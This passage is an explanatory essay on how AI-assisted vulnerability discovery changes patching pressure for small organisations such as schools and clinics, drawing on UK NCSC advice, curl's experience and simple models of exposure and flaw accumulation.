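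By convention, a finder who reports a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. That delay is long enough for an organisation that updates monthly only if attackers need the published details. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that they no longer do. An AI agent can find the flaw from public clues, which in an open-source project include the repaired code. Attackers already seemed to be trying this after the fixes of 21 October.

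Suppose a working attack appears three days after a fix is released, and a school installs updates once a month. The school is exposed for an average of about 12 days per flaw. If defenders use AI to find the flaw a year earlier, that average stays the same. If they find three times as many flaws, the school is exposed three times as often. Updating every night would prevent this exposure, because the school would install each fix before the attack appeared.

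The school still wouldn't be safer if nobody looked, because the flaws are there anyway and attackers with their own models may find them first. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the same problems if curl had not asked for Anthropic's 45 reports. But a search makes the school safer only if the school can keep up with the repairs. Kinchlow makes the same point about larger companies, where a finished patch can wait for the next maintenance period while attackers are already at work.

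### The UK NCSC's advice

In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the UK NCSC told organisations to get ready for a wave of updates that would address decades of "technical debt", a problem its Italian counterpart also warned about. By November the NCSC's tone was sharper. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, calls for urgent investment, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

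Much of the practical advice is old. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that the NCSC still emphasises basic practices, which help against attacks that exploit familiar weaknesses. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) added that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A small organisation therefore has reason to spend more on fixing the same weaknesses.

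The best reason for repeating the basics is that they don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic gives this reason for recommending the standard controls of the UK NCSC and its American counterparts, such as safer default settings, a second check at login and full logs. A second login check can stop an intruder with a stolen password even if a school hasn't installed last week's updates. The school still needs those updates, because the check does nothing against a flaw that bypasses the login.

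The agency also publishes ten questions for organisations that want to use AI to find weaknesses. AISI recommends them to anyone considering a search like its own, because it thinks defenders should first be sure they can handle the findings. That is the right order for most small organisations. A school that has not yet turned on automatic updates would gain more from doing so than from a list of 70 weaknesses.

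### What a school or clinic can do itself

A head teacher or practice manager can do some of this work without a specialist. They can require automatic updates wherever the software allows them, a second check for every login, the removal of unused accounts, and a backup that an intruder could not reach from the office network. They can also disconnect systems that no longer need to be online. By asking who controls each account, they may also discover a problem like DPP's before an attacker does.

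Suppliers have to do most of the remaining work. Only the maker of a records system can repair it, and a small organisation usually depends on its IT provider to install urgent fixes and read alerts. The useful questions are therefore how soon the contract requires the provider to install a critical update, whether that includes weekends, and who can shut down a machine at 3am. A provider that kept a promise to install urgent updates within two days would have closed the gap in the example above before the attack appeared.

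Other work, such as scanning for known weaknesses, makes sense only if many organisations share it. One central team can scan a thousand councils for far less than it would cost for each council to hire someone. Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously scans the internet-facing systems of public bodies, including health organisations and local authorities. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* reports the government's claim that the service has greatly reduced the time it takes to fix some of the most serious weaknesses.

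But the service can only warn. The government's science department has more than half a million web domains to watch over and cannot work directly with every body that owns one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. It passes warnings on through channels that include a UK NCSC portal, and tries not to send so many that people stop reading them. A council with vacant IT posts may receive a warning and have nobody to act on it. An outside scan also misses weaknesses inside the network, such as the path AISI found. The service is built for public bodies, so it does not cover charities and private firms.

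Old systems are the hardest to fix. *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, from Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (NAO), explains that their makers have often stopped updating them and that few people still know how to maintain them. The government estimated that in 2019 it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget on keeping such systems running. An AI search for weaknesses cannot produce an update that the maker will not release. A clinic can isolate an old machine for a while, but if it needs that machine to see patients, somebody eventually has to pay for a new one.

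Public money could also go to the maintainers of open-source projects. A grant that pays for one more developer at a project like curl would help every school, hospital and firm whose equipment contains curl, none of which would fund that help alone. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes technology companies working together to protect open-source software. Small organisations depend on such efforts without having a say in them.

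### Whether AI will favour defenders in the long run

In the long run, Anthropic expects developers to use AI to catch flaws before they release software, eventually making important code much harder to attack and hacking far less common. It considers the present a dangerous transition, in which AI finds flaws faster than people repair them.

For that to happen, defenders have to remove flaws faster than they add new ones. Suppose a software company adds 10 serious flaws a month and removes 5% of those present. The total levels off at 200, where the 5% removed each month equals the 10 added. If AI helps the company remove 25% a month, the total falls to 40. But if AI also lets the company write five times as much code of the same quality, it adds 50 flaws a month and the total returns to 200. Anthropic's hope therefore depends on AI also making new code safer.

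Curl offers some support for the optimists. Its maintainers find that new flaws are slowly getting harder to find, and as of May the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. But by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and they saw no end to the reports. In Firefox, a better model found over ten times as many flaws in much the same program, so a clean result may show only that the current model has reached its limit. Defenders would have to search again with each new model, before attackers get one as good. Open-weight models are roughly 4 to 7 months behind, which gives defenders a little time to do this.

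The pessimistic case could come about without attackers having better AI, as long as fixes keep reaching users slowly, old systems stay in service and people keep reusing passwords. Attackers could then study each published fix to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Better code would also do little to stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. This seems the more likely outcome for small organisations over the next few years, because nearly everything it describes is already happening.

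Both forecasts may come true, but for different organizations. Makers of browsers and large cloud services control their own code, employ people to repair it and can update users automatically, so AI could well make their products safer. An office with an unsupported server doesn't get that benefit, and it faces attackers who search more thoroughly for weaknesses every year. If the office moves its files to a well-run service that updates automatically, much of the repair work passes to people who can keep up with it, though the office must still protect its own passwords.
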